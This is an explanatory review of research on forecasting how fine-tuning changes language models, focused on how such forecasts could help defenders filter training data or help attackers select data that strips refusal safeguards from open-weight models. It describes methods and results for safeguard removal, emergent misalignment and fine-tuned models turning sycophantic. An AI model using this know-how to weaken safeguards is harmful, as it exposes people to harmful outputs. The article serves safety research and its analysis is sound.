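# Dual-use risks of tools that cheaply forecast the outcome of fine-tuning runs

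## What is a fine-tuning forecast, and why might it be misused?

A fine-tuning forecast is an estimate, made before the full training run, of how fine-tuning a language model on a particular dataset will change it. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and it is the usual way to turn a general chatbot into a specialized one, such as a legal assistant. It can also weaken the model's safeguards (here, its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests). For a long time, developers could only learn the effects of fine-tuning by training the model and then testing it. Since 2025, researchers have built tools that estimate these effects in advance, some without training the model at all. Developers can use such tools to help preserve a model's safeguards, but other people might use them to help remove those safeguards.

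### Open weights, fine-tuning and refusal

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, while a closed model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor its use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and that users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model much more easily than those of a closed one.

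Fine-tuning comes in three main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests with the desired answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In preference-based training, the developer supplies a preferred and a rejected answer to each request, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

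Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheap by training far fewer numbers. For a weight matrix W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full fine-tuning may change all 16.8 million. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096). The model then computes with W′ = W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank, here 8, and α is a scaling constant. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

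Developers use the same methods to teach models to refuse, training them first on demonstrations of polite refusals and then on preference data in which the refusal is the preferred response. The usual measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 0.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, before any further training.

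Forecasters mostly work with two kinds of quantity from inside a model, its activations and the features derived from them. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. They are hard to interpret directly, so researchers often pass them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites them as a few active features. Many of these features match recognisable concepts, such as a mathematical definition.

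The other quantity is the gradient. The loss on a training example is a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the desired answer. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that would raise that loss fastest, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. An example's gradient therefore previews how training on it would change the model, regardless of how the text looks to a reader. Gradients can be very large. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the gradient for a single layer of the model has more than 26 million values per example.

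### Magnitude, direction and attribution

A forecast can predict how much a behaviour will change, in which direction, or which training examples are responsible. People tend to conflate these, but the differences matter a lot for misuse.

Suppose a model answers 40% of harmful test requests, someone could fine-tune it on any of three datasets, and the forecasts are perfect.

| Dataset | Rate before | Rate after | Forecast of magnitude | Forecast of direction |
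|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 40% | 41% | 1 point | slightly up |
| Short how-to answers | 40% | 70% | 30 points | up |
| Counselling talks with careful refusals | 40% | 10% | 30 points | down |

A developer who has only the magnitudes can tell that the recipes are safe, but can't distinguish the how-to answers from the counselling talks. Rejecting both would discard the only dataset that would have strengthened the safeguards. An attacker with the same magnitudes can't distinguish them either, and would have a 50% chance of producing a model that refuses more than before by choosing one at random. If the forecast also gives the direction, both can tell which dataset to pick.

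(There is a wrinkle. A model that starts at 0.7% has almost nowhere to go but up, so for a well-safeguarded model a forecast of the size of the change in this particular rate would give away the direction too.)

Existing magnitude scores are less specific, however. The SAE-based score proposed in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly fine-tuning will affect a model's performance in a given subject, but not whether performance will improve or decline. A large internal change also doesn't necessarily mean weaker refusal. Cao and colleagues found that every fine-tune they made substantially shifted the model's internal state just before the answer begins. Even in the models that kept refusing, the median shift was 0.84 times the distance between harmful and harmless requests before fine-tuning.

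Some existing methods forecast the direction in which fine-tuning will change a model. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the direction and size of the change for a whole dataset, and leaves single examples to future work. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that fine-tuning will meaningfully increase a named failing, such as deception or sycophancy.

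Attribution can be done for individual training examples. Suppose the how-to dataset holds 1,000 answers and 100 of them cause nearly all the damage. A developer who knows which 100 can delete them and keep the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give every training example a continuous risk score. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, rank the 939,343 examples in a dataset by risk and remove the riskiest fifth.

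### With or without a trial run

A training-free forecast does not update the target model's parameters. Other forecasts need a short trial run first. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) train the model for 100 steps, record how the loss and gradients behave, combine those readings with dataset statistics, and predict the finished model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. The developer then decides whether to go ahead with the full run. In their example, ten candidate runs take about 30 GPU-hours without screening and 18.7 with it.

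*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) distinguishes cases in which an early trial run is informative from those in which it is redundant or structurally limited. It also warns against using a prediction in place of proper evaluation after fine-tuning.

Trial runs save less work in forecasting damage to safeguards, because the fine-tuning runs that cause it can be very short. Cao and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, so a 100-step trial would have been half the full run. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the first 25 steps had already produced 9 of the eventual 22 points of extra harmful compliance, so even a short trial would have done part of the damage it was meant to predict. For small fine-tunes, only forecasts that need no training, or whose preparation can be reused across many datasets, could save much work.

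### Why harmless-looking data can weaken safeguards

None of this would be needed if one could read the training data and spot the trouble. Often one cannot.

Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. After they fine-tuned it on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and helpful answers, it began to lay out a plan. A fresh copy given the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still refused. Nothing in either dataset concerns robbery. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models, all trained on ordinary data.

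What goes wrong seems to be fairly specific. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request it worked as well as ever in all 138. At the last position before the answer begins, it kept only a median 38% of its original separation in the models whose refusal had weakened, against 87% in the others. So the information that a request is harmful is still present, and the model refuses less anyway. (The study makes no claim that the change at that position causes the lost refusals.)

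Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar explanation by a different method in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that refusal training mostly builds a narrow route from the model's internal representation of harm to a refusal at the output, and that a little ordinary fine-tuning disturbs this route while leaving general knowledge mostly intact. Reddy and colleagues have a simpler guess, that examples in which a request is immediately followed by a direct answer may reinforce a general habit of immediate compliance, though they label this as only suggestive.

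Preference data can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, left a model less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that coax a model past its refusals) than it was after supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including differences nobody meant to reward.

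A related phenomenon is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. In the standard example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives malicious advice on matters unrelated to programming. Someone reading the training data might well notice the insecure code, but would find no malicious advice there.

Reading the training data carefully does not reliably reveal what fine-tuning on it will do. For *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues prepared 8,747 training examples that people and language models had screened to exclude any apparent connection with Ronald Reagan. A 14-billion-parameter model named Reagan as its favourite leader 9.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 98.4% of the time afterwards. A keyword search of the data and a reading by GPT-4o had both put the risk at zero. Reddy and colleagues had a language model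 grade a large public dataset for safety and discarded the worst-scoring fifth. Under an automated jailbreak, a small model trained on the remainder complied with 47.3% of harmful requests, compared with 47.7% for one trained on the full dataset.

Rules of thumb about subject matter are also unreliable. In Cao's experiments, the mathematics problems left refusal intact in every model but one. But in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that random mathematics data was more damaging to an older Llama model than random everyday instructions.

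In a broader test, Chen and colleagues asked 17 leading AI models to read samples of training data and predict the outcome. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Reading is still useful as a starting point. The group's best forecaster begins with an AI system's reading of the data, adds statistics from earlier fine-tuning runs, and scores 0.80.

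A forecast computed from the model and the data alone also cannot predict the variation caused by the random seed. When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tune with the same model and data, changing only the seed, the harmful-compliance rate differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

### The dual-use question

A score that helps developers decide which data to remove can also help someone else choose harmful data to keep. This requires no new method, only sorting the list in the opposite order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the impact statement of their risk-scoring paper, where they write that malicious actors could in theory use such techniques to "deliberately select data that maximally degrades model safety".

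The concern has some experimental support. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had complied with none of their harmful test requests, on 100 harmless-looking examples. The model then complied with 13% of the requests when the examples were drawn at random from Alpaca, and with 71% when they were the 100 whose activations most resembled those of known harmful examples. Ranking examples this way requires no fine-tuning.

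However, stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model may already be so easy that a forecast adds nothing. As evidence, one hundred openly harmful examples in the same experiment brought the rate to 66%, nearly as high as the carefully chosen harmless examples did. Customers of a company's fine-tuning service might need harmless-looking data to get past a filter, but nobody filters the data people use to fine-tune weights they have downloaded.

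Guo and colleagues report that the choice of fine-tuning examples hardly matters. Random examples, examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety and examples whose gradients conflicted least all broke refusal to a similar degree, and 100 ordinary examples could push the harmful-compliance rate as high as 85.7%. They used different models and test requests from He and colleagues, so both results can be right, but the results have opposite implications for whether a forecast would help an attacker.

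The dispute is over uplift, which is what a tool adds to an actor's ability beyond what the actor could do without it. Bengio and colleagues describe a parallel concept for model releases, marginal risk, and warn that increases that each look acceptable can add up to a substantial one. The baseline may also change, because developers are working on tamper resistance, the degree to which safeguards survive deliberate modification of the weights. If they succeed, untargeted attempts will fail more often, and knowing in advance which data work will be more useful, provided that the forecasts are still accurate on the hardened models.

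## How can a model's internal activations predict what fine-tuning will do?

How much uplift a forecast gives depends on its accuracy. Several research groups have tried to forecast the results of fine-tuning from activations alone. They run the training data through the model without updating its parameters, then use the resulting activations to predict how training would change the model.

Later training seems to reuse much of what a model already contains, which gives some reason to expect that activations can help predict its effects. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers took early versions of a model and extracted directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. Adding these directions to the finished chat model's activations still changed how strongly it showed those traits. So activations recorded before later training can carry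 information about behaviour afterwards. To forecast a fine-tuning run, a tool must also predict how far, and which way, the particular dataset will push the model.

### Worked answers in place of training

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang and colleagues proposed the SAE-based Transferability Score, which builds on an experiment measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's SAE features. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems. Of the model's 28,672 SAE features, 100 accounted for a quarter of the total change. Switching off the most-changed features quickly ruined the model's performance in mathematics, while switching off random ones had little effect.

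If a developer knew those 100 features in advance, they could check which other subjects depend on them. Normally they would have to fine-tune the model to identify the features. Zhang and colleagues instead use in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

In the first step, they record the features for each training question x twice, once for the question alone and once with two worked answers from the training set placed in front of it. Writing h_j for the activity of feature j, they calculate

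change_j = average over x of [h_j(x) − h_j(worked answers, x)]²

and keep the 100 features with the largest change. Call this set D.

In the second step, they take questions from some other subject, such as law, and add up how active the features in D are:

score(law) = average over law questions of the sum of h_j(question) for all j in D

Suppose D held only three features. If engineering questions activate them at 4, 2 and 3, and law questions at 0, 1 and 0, then engineering scores 9 and law scores 1, so the forecast is that fine-tuning will affect engineering more. A second version of the score replaces each feature's activity with the squared change in that activity caused by five worked answers from the new subject.

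The first step works well. Of the 100 features identified from the worked answers, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average. The overlap was 62 for training on programming problems and 57 for training on conversations about mental health. It was much lower for raw activations than for SAE features, since fine-tuning spreads its changes more evenly across raw activations.

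To test the whole score, Zhang and colleagues compared it with the actual change in performance on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in 14 subjects. They report Pearson correlations, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Model fine-tuned on LIMO | Score from activity | Score from worked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.81 |
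| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The worked-answer version also reached correlations of 0.77 for the programming data and 0.71 for the mental health data. Simpler measures did badly, with correlations of only 0.11 for the similarity between the training data and the other subject and 0.03 for raw activations, so finding the right 100 features evidently matters.

These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, though, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them on subjects chosen after fine-tuning for having changed the most or the least in performance. Leaving out the subjects in between usually makes a correlation stronger than it would be across all 14, and someone forecasting before fine-tuning could not select subjects this way.

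The score also depends on the quality of the SAE. The correlation for Gemma fell from 0.78 to 0.65 with SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once and so separated concepts less cleanly.

For safeguards, the bigger limitation is that the score forecasts the size of a change in performance but not its direction. Zhang and colleagues' reason is that performance fell almost everywhere, so subjects differed mainly in how much it fell. Llama got worse in all 14 subjects, by 12.0 points in engineering at most and 0.1 in business at least. The only gains they list for the other two models are 1.5 points in biology and 0.3 in history for Qwen, and 1.4 in mathematics for Gemma. Always predicting a decline would have been right in nearly every case, so these experiments could hardly have tested a forecast of direction even if the score had provided one.

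A forecast that gives only the size of a change can still be useful for ordinary performance. The researchers knew that engineering was at greater risk than law, so they added 220 training examples, divided between the two subjects in proportion to their scores. The resulting model did about equally well in both subjects and kept most of the improvement in mathematics (5.4 points instead of 6.6).

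None of the experiments measured refusal. If harmful requests replaced the law questions, a high score would mean that those requests activate the features that fine-tuning will change. Refusal could still weaken, strengthen or stay the same. Cao and colleagues found that even the models that kept refusing had changed a lot internally, which is a reason to doubt that the size of the change alone would predict the effect on refusal.

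The method also does poorly on reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on mathematics, the correlation was low. It became strong again when they replaced the 100 predicted features with the 100 that had actually changed most, so the method's first step, predicting the features, had failed, but its second step still worked. Reinforcement learning has no fixed reference answers because the model writes its own, so it is hard to know which worked answers to put in the prompt.

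### Adding a dataset's average to the model

Wang and colleagues' *From Data to Behavior* introduced Manipulating Data Features, a method that aims to forecast the direction in which fine-tuning will change a model's behavior. It alters the activations of the model that has not yet been fine-tuned and observes how the model then behaves, instead of looking for features.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with its own activations. Wang and colleagues run all n training examples through the model and record the activations at the last token (word fragment) of each. They then average these, separately for every layer l:

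m_l = (1/n) × (h_1,l + h_2,l + … + h_n,l)

Next they ask the untrained model a set of test questions. While it processes them, they add the average to its own activations a_l, multiplied by a scaling factor α:

new a_l = a_l + α × m_l

The model answers each question ten times in this altered state, and the forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If the altered model names the panda as its favourite animal in a quarter of its answers, the forecast is that a model fine-tuned on this dataset will do so a quarter of the time.

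This resembles activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. They usually find that direction by subtracting the average activation for texts that do not show a trait from the average for texts that do. Wang and colleagues use an average without subtracting anything, so it contains everything the examples have in common, including much that the model would have done anyway and that training would hardly change.

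There is evidence that the average also contains the hidden signal. In one test, researchers converted the activations at various points in the examples into word probabilities. Early in the text, "New York City" had about the same probability in examples from a dataset with a hidden preference for New York as in ordinary examples. Later in the text, it had a higher probability in the examples from that dataset, although none of them had any apparent connection with the city.

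For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues prepared four datasets with hidden preferences and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each. The figures below show the percentage of answers that name the favoured item.

| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
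| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The panda and UK forecasts are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction, but it predicted a rise of 12.6 points and the actual rise was 89. The New York forecast predicted a small rise, but the preference almost disappeared.

As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on ordinary data without any hidden preference, and its preference for New York also fell in that run, from 75.8% to 0.8%. The method had forecast no large change. They print such forecasts as 0.00, so this wrong forecast looks almost exactly right in their results. They leave the explanation for the drop to future work.

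More data apparently would not have fixed the Reagan forecast. At a scaling factor of 1, the method forecast 15.6% with only four training examples and 16.6% with 256. Raising the scaling factor to 2 increased the forecasts to around 20%, but at 3 the model began to produce repetitive nonsense and the forecasts fell to between 0% and 12%. It seems that the altered model breaks down long before it can imitate a change as large as the one that fine-tuning produced. A forecast for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was also too low, with 23.2% predicted for pandas and 63.4% observed.

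The choice of scaling factor raises a further doubt. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and write that they took "the best result" as the forecast. If that means the result closest to the actual outcome, nobody could identify it before training. Their appendix describes a different rule, under which they take the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. That rule can be applied before training, but it favours forecasts of a large effect. They also count changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varies by model and task. A stricter test would fix these choices on some datasets and then forecast others, much as Chen and colleagues tested their data-reading forecaster on models and datasets held out from its development.

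### Choosing between datasets

The experiments most relevant to safeguards used four other datasets. Two contained 100 everyday instructions each, one touching on safety topics and one not. The other two contained 6,000 programming answers each, one with secure code and one with insecure code. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset and measured how often it complied with 200 attack prompts. Before fine-tuning, it complied 40.75% of the time.

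| Dataset | Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Forecast rank | Outcome rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, safety topics | 47.25 | 41.85 | 2 | 4 |
| Instructions, no safety topics | 52.10 | 44.85 | 1 | 3 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 | 3 | 1 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 | 4 | 2 |

(Rank 1 is the most harmful.)

All four forecasts and all four outcomes were above 40.75%, so the method correctly predicted in each case that fine-tuning would weaken the model's safeguards.

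But somebody choosing between datasets needs the order, and a rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Each dataset here is two places away from its correct rank, so the squared differences are 4, 4, 4 and 4, which add up to 16. Spearman's formula for n items gives

1 − 6 × 16 / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 96/60 = −0.6

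The forecasts wrongly ranked both instruction datasets as more damaging than both programming datasets. An attacker looking for the most damaging dataset would have picked the instructions without safety topics, which ranked third out of four in actual damage, and a defender looking for the safest would have picked the insecure code, which ranked second and is the kind of data researchers use to produce emergent misalignment. The forecasts did order the datasets correctly within each pair. Instructions without safety topics did more damage than instructions with them, and secure code, surprisingly, did more than insecure code.

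With only four datasets, randomly shuffled forecasts would produce a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower about one time in five (5 of the 24 possible orders). The outcomes also span only 6 points. Cao and colleagues found that repeating a fine-tune with a different random seed typically moves the harmful-compliance rate by 5 points, so a second round of training might well have put these datasets in another order. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method ranks datasets badly, but it gives no evidence that the method can rank them well, as a person selecting data would need it to.

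The sizes of the forecasts are also unimpressive. They missed the outcome by 4.0 points on average, only slightly less than the 4.2 points from assuming that fine-tuning would change nothing and predicting 40.75% all four times.

For at least one of the four datasets, part of the forecast rise may come from disturbing the model and have little to do with the data. If a dataset's average captured what the model was about to learn, subtracting it should lower the rate. Subtraction did so for the Reagan data, and more or less did so for the instructions without safety topics, where a scaling factor of −2 gave 40.35% compliance and a factor of 2 gave 52.10%. But for the instructions with safety topics, subtracting the average with a factor of −2 raised compliance to 48.00%, slightly more than the 47.25% reached by adding it with a factor of 2. Random vectors lowered compliance to 35.68%, so not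 every disturbance weakens refusal.

For both instruction datasets, the reported forecast is the highest reading in the range the researchers searched, which starts at 0, where the model is unaltered. If they always took the highest reading, the method could never have forecast a fall, so it would have missed any dataset that strengthens refusal, like the counselling talks in the earlier example.

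Wang and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that every example in their biased datasets came from the same biased source. In a realistic dataset, a few harmful examples might be mixed with thousands of ordinary ones, and averaging would dilute their effect.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, use preference data, which includes rejected answers. These answers show what training will push the model away from, providing a contrast that Wang and colleagues' average lacks.

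Their forecast builds on a known result about preference-based training. If training reached its ideal endpoint, the probability of each answer would be

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x before training, and π*(y|x) is the probability afterwards. The reward r(x, y) measures how strongly the preference data favour that answer, and β sets how heavily training penalises drift from the original model. The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The formula is called an exponential tilt because it shifts the original probabilities towards the rewarded answers.

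Suppose a model complies with a risky request 10% of the time and otherwise refuses. If the preference data reward compliance by one unit more than refusal and β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of compliance by e², or about 7.4, and compliance rises to 45%. If the data instead reward refusal by the same margin, compliance falls to about 1.5%.

Nobody knows the reward for every possible answer, so Bhalla and colleagues break it down into concepts, such as politeness, bold text or refusal. If the concepts are statistically independent, the formula becomes a sum:

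log π*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) × [log c₁(x, y) + log c₂(x, y) + …] + a constant

where each c measures how strongly the answer expresses one concept. Training should then promote the concepts that are more common in the preferred answers and suppress those that are more common in the rejected ones. To make a forecast, one has to find the concepts that separate the two.

The researchers compared 259,842 pairs of answers from Dolci, an open preference dataset. Because SAE features are often too narrow to count as concepts, they grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. For each pair of answers and each cluster, they counted the features present only in the preferred answer, subtracted the number present only in the rejected answer, and divided by the number of features in the cluster. If a cluster has 20 features, of which 8 appear only in the preferred answer and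 2 only in the rejected one, the result is (8 − 2)/20 = 0.3.

They also sorted the pairs into 512 topics by the concepts that appear in either answer. At this stage they ignored which answer was preferred, because using that information would have built the result into the test. Then they used Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to compare each cluster's average within a topic with its average in the rest of the data. They needed this comparison because preferred answers may, for example, be longer in general, and longer answers contain more of almost everything.

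With 814 clusters and 512 topics, there are more than 400,000 combinations, and some will show large differences by chance. The researchers therefore split the data in half and kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves. A difference due to chance would pass this check half the time, so they also ranked the remaining differences by the smaller of their effects in the two halves.

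The output is a list of statements such as "on this topic, the preferred answers contain more of this concept". A second version starts with one kind of request and looks for concepts that distinguish the preferred answers to it. This matters for refusal because a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests and one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice could have the same overall count of refusals.

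### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with direct preference optimization (DPO). They had the model answer Dolci requests before and after training, and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). For the version that starts from the request, R² was 0.58. The researchers think this figure is lower because many kinds of request make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model's behaviour noticeably.

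Goodfire writes in *Predictive Data Debugging*, its account for a wider audience, that its prediction "holds up at R² = 0.9 against what the model actually learns". That is a fair description for the concepts that the SAE can detect, on one dataset and one model. Each point in the comparison is a cluster of features, so the figure indicates how well the method distinguishes large effects from small ones, and increases from decreases, within a single dataset. It doesn't indicate how well the method would rank several datasets by how much they damage refusal. Testing that would require training a model on each of many datasets and comparing the results, as in the four-row table above but with far more rows.

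The figure also concerns the activity of features, and a change in feature activity doesn't translate directly into a harmful-compliance rate.

Even so, of the three methods, only this one has correctly forecast a change in refusal and identified the examples responsible. Bhalla and colleagues found groups of examples in Dolci where the preferred answer complies with an unsafe request. Often the request sets up a fictional world without ethics, and the preferred answer plays along while the rejected one declines. They predicted that training on Dolci would weaken refusal, and it did. They found the same decline in three other models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters and learned from a different preference dataset. Goodfire then used the method to repair the damage. The forecast did not, however, estimate how many more harmful requests the model would answer.

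The method can also reveal effects that few people would think to test for. Goodfire expected DPO on Dolci to make the model more sycophantic in general, but standard tests found almost no change. The request-based analysis pointed to a much narrower effect, in which the trained model praised users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Another group of examples contained requests for fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas until the fish die. The preferred answers included the scene, while the rejected ones were refusals, and the trained model complied enthusiastically with such requests.

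As further validation, Goodfire planted an error by rewriting about 5% of the training data so that the preferred answers mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions. Goodfire reports that it could find and fix the problem. In the paper's version, however, the researchers built their goblin detector from examples they had written for the purpose, so they already knew what to look for. The experiment is therefore a better test of the repair than of the forecast.

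The weakest part of the theory is probably its assumption that concepts are independent. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text, others such as emoji and tables usually declined too. They suspect that many of their detectors respond to a general "style" rather than the specific habit. Refusal may be just as hard to separate into independent concepts. They note that good safeguards distinguish between harmful requests, harmless requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. A dataset could push these in different directions, and a single sum over concepts would not capture that well.

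Forecasting the fine-tunes that He and colleagues or Cao and colleagues studied faces a more practical obstacle, because those fine-tunes were supervised, with one answer per request and no alternative to compare it with. Bhalla and colleagues built a variant for such data and used it to look for more of the fan fiction, but the R² of 0.9 applies only to preference data.

### Predicting where misbehaviour will appear

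Fine-tuning does not affect all of a model's answers equally. A model with emergent misalignment may give terrible advice in reply to one question and a perfectly decent answer to the next. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated whether activations recorded before fine-tuning can predict which questions will bring out the bad behaviour. (This is a different group from the one behind the Transferability Score.)

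They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code. Each fine-tuned model answered every test question 50 or 100 times, and an AI judge scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The researchers also ran the text of each question through the models as they were before this fine-tuning and recorded the activations. They measured these activations along 150 random directions and fitted a Lasso regression, a linear formula that drops the least useful inputs, to predict each question's harmlessness score.

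On questions left out of the fitting, the R² was between 0.22 and 0.52. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for guessing the average score every time. Activations from the original pretrained models, before they had learned to follow instructions, predicted the scores about as well.

This is a forecast only in a limited sense, because the regression must be fitted to scores measured after fine-tuning. Someone who has already fine-tuned a model and tested it on a few hundred questions could use the regression to guess how the model will answer others. The regression would not help them choose between two datasets before training on either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also note that activations from before fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the same model misbehaves on different questions depending on the fine-tuning data.

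Another of their results might be more useful before a fine-tuning run. They measured how much the activations for each test question overlapped with those for the training questions before fine-tuning, and how similarly the two sets of activations had moved afterwards. Activations that overlapped more tended to move more similarly. Halfway through the model's layers, the overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with about 3% for a control that used random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%.

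Calculating the overlap requires no training, and the result might indicate how far a dataset's effects will spread. It can't indicate whether those effects are good or bad, because the calculation leaves out the training answers, which the researchers regard as the main influence on which direction the model moves. Their three tests also used only Qwen models and only harmful training data. They plan to add harmless data, where people most need forecasts, because anyone can guess that training on dangerous financial advice will make a model worse.

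## How can gradients show which training data will weaken safeguards?

The activation-based forecasts were worst at predicting the direction of a change. Gradients are better suited to predicting direction because comparing two gradients gives a positive or negative number. They also work on ordinary supervised data.

### One training step

Let the safety loss be the model's loss on a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. It is low when the model is likely to refuse. Write g_safe for the gradient of this loss, g_train for the gradient of the loss on a training example, θ for the model's parameters and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One training step moves the parameters to

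θ′ = θ − η × g_train

When parameters move a short distance, a smooth loss changes by roughly its gradient times the move. (This is the first-order Taylor approximation.) So

change in safety loss ≈ g_safe · (θ′ − θ) = −η × (g_safe · g_train)

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

A model with two parameters might have a safety gradient of (2, −1) and a training gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the safety loss by 0.3. The step raises the first parameter by 0.1, which adds 0.2 to the safety loss, and lowers the second by 0.1, which adds another 0.1. With a training gradient of (1, 1), the dot product would be 1 and the safety loss would fall by 0.1.

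A step on several examples uses the average of their gradients, so the forecast for the whole batch is the average of the forecasts for its members. This makes it easy to trace the forecast to individual examples. Each example gets the score −g_safe · g_train, and the examples with the highest scores are the riskiest. Many tools compare examples with unsafe answers instead of refusals, which reverses the sign, so the risky examples are those whose gradients point the same way as the gradients of the unsafe answers.

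### Compressing a million gradients

A full gradient has one number for every parameter. Even for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 600 million parameters, one gradient takes up 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing a gradient for each of the nearly one million examples in Tulu 3, the dataset that Reddy and colleagues ranked, would take more than a petabyte.

SimpleLoRIF compresses each layer's gradient without building it in full. The gradient is a sum of products of two vectors, one describing the layer's input and the other how the loss changes with the layer's output. SimpleLoRIF uses fixed random matrices to shrink each vector to 32 numbers, which turns the gradient into a 32 by 32 table. These random projections preserve dot products on average. SimpleLoRIF then approximates the table by the product of two vectors, u and v, storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.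 It measures the similarity of two examples by summing (u · u′) × (v · v′) over all layers.

The method also uses gradients from only the last four blocks of layers, so the backward computation can stop early. With these shortcuts, processing Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Reddy and colleagues then scored each example by its similarity to clusters drawn from a set of 43,469 unsafe answers.

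The method is based on an earlier one that corrects for the curvature of the loss, but it omits that correction because the goal was only to rank examples. The scores therefore indicate which examples are riskier than others, but not how much the harmful-compliance rate will rise.

Much of the data that the scores flagged looks harmless. In one mathematics collection, the filter picked examples containing a Python error message at 1.71 times its usual rate. In another collection, it picked requests for a simple Python function at 1.74 times the usual rate and calculus problems at about half the usual rate. It also tended to pick arithmetic word problems solved in prose. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether any of these patterns causes the damage.

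Some of the choices are odd. The filter picked 39% of WildJailbreak, a collection that includes refusals of harmful requests, and one of the examples it picked is a flat refusal. A refusal shares its subject with an unsafe answer, and the score never subtracts the similarity to safe answers on the same subject, which may be why. (An older gradient score by He and colleagues does subtract it, but it worked less well as a filter in the same experiments.)

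### Before and after the damage

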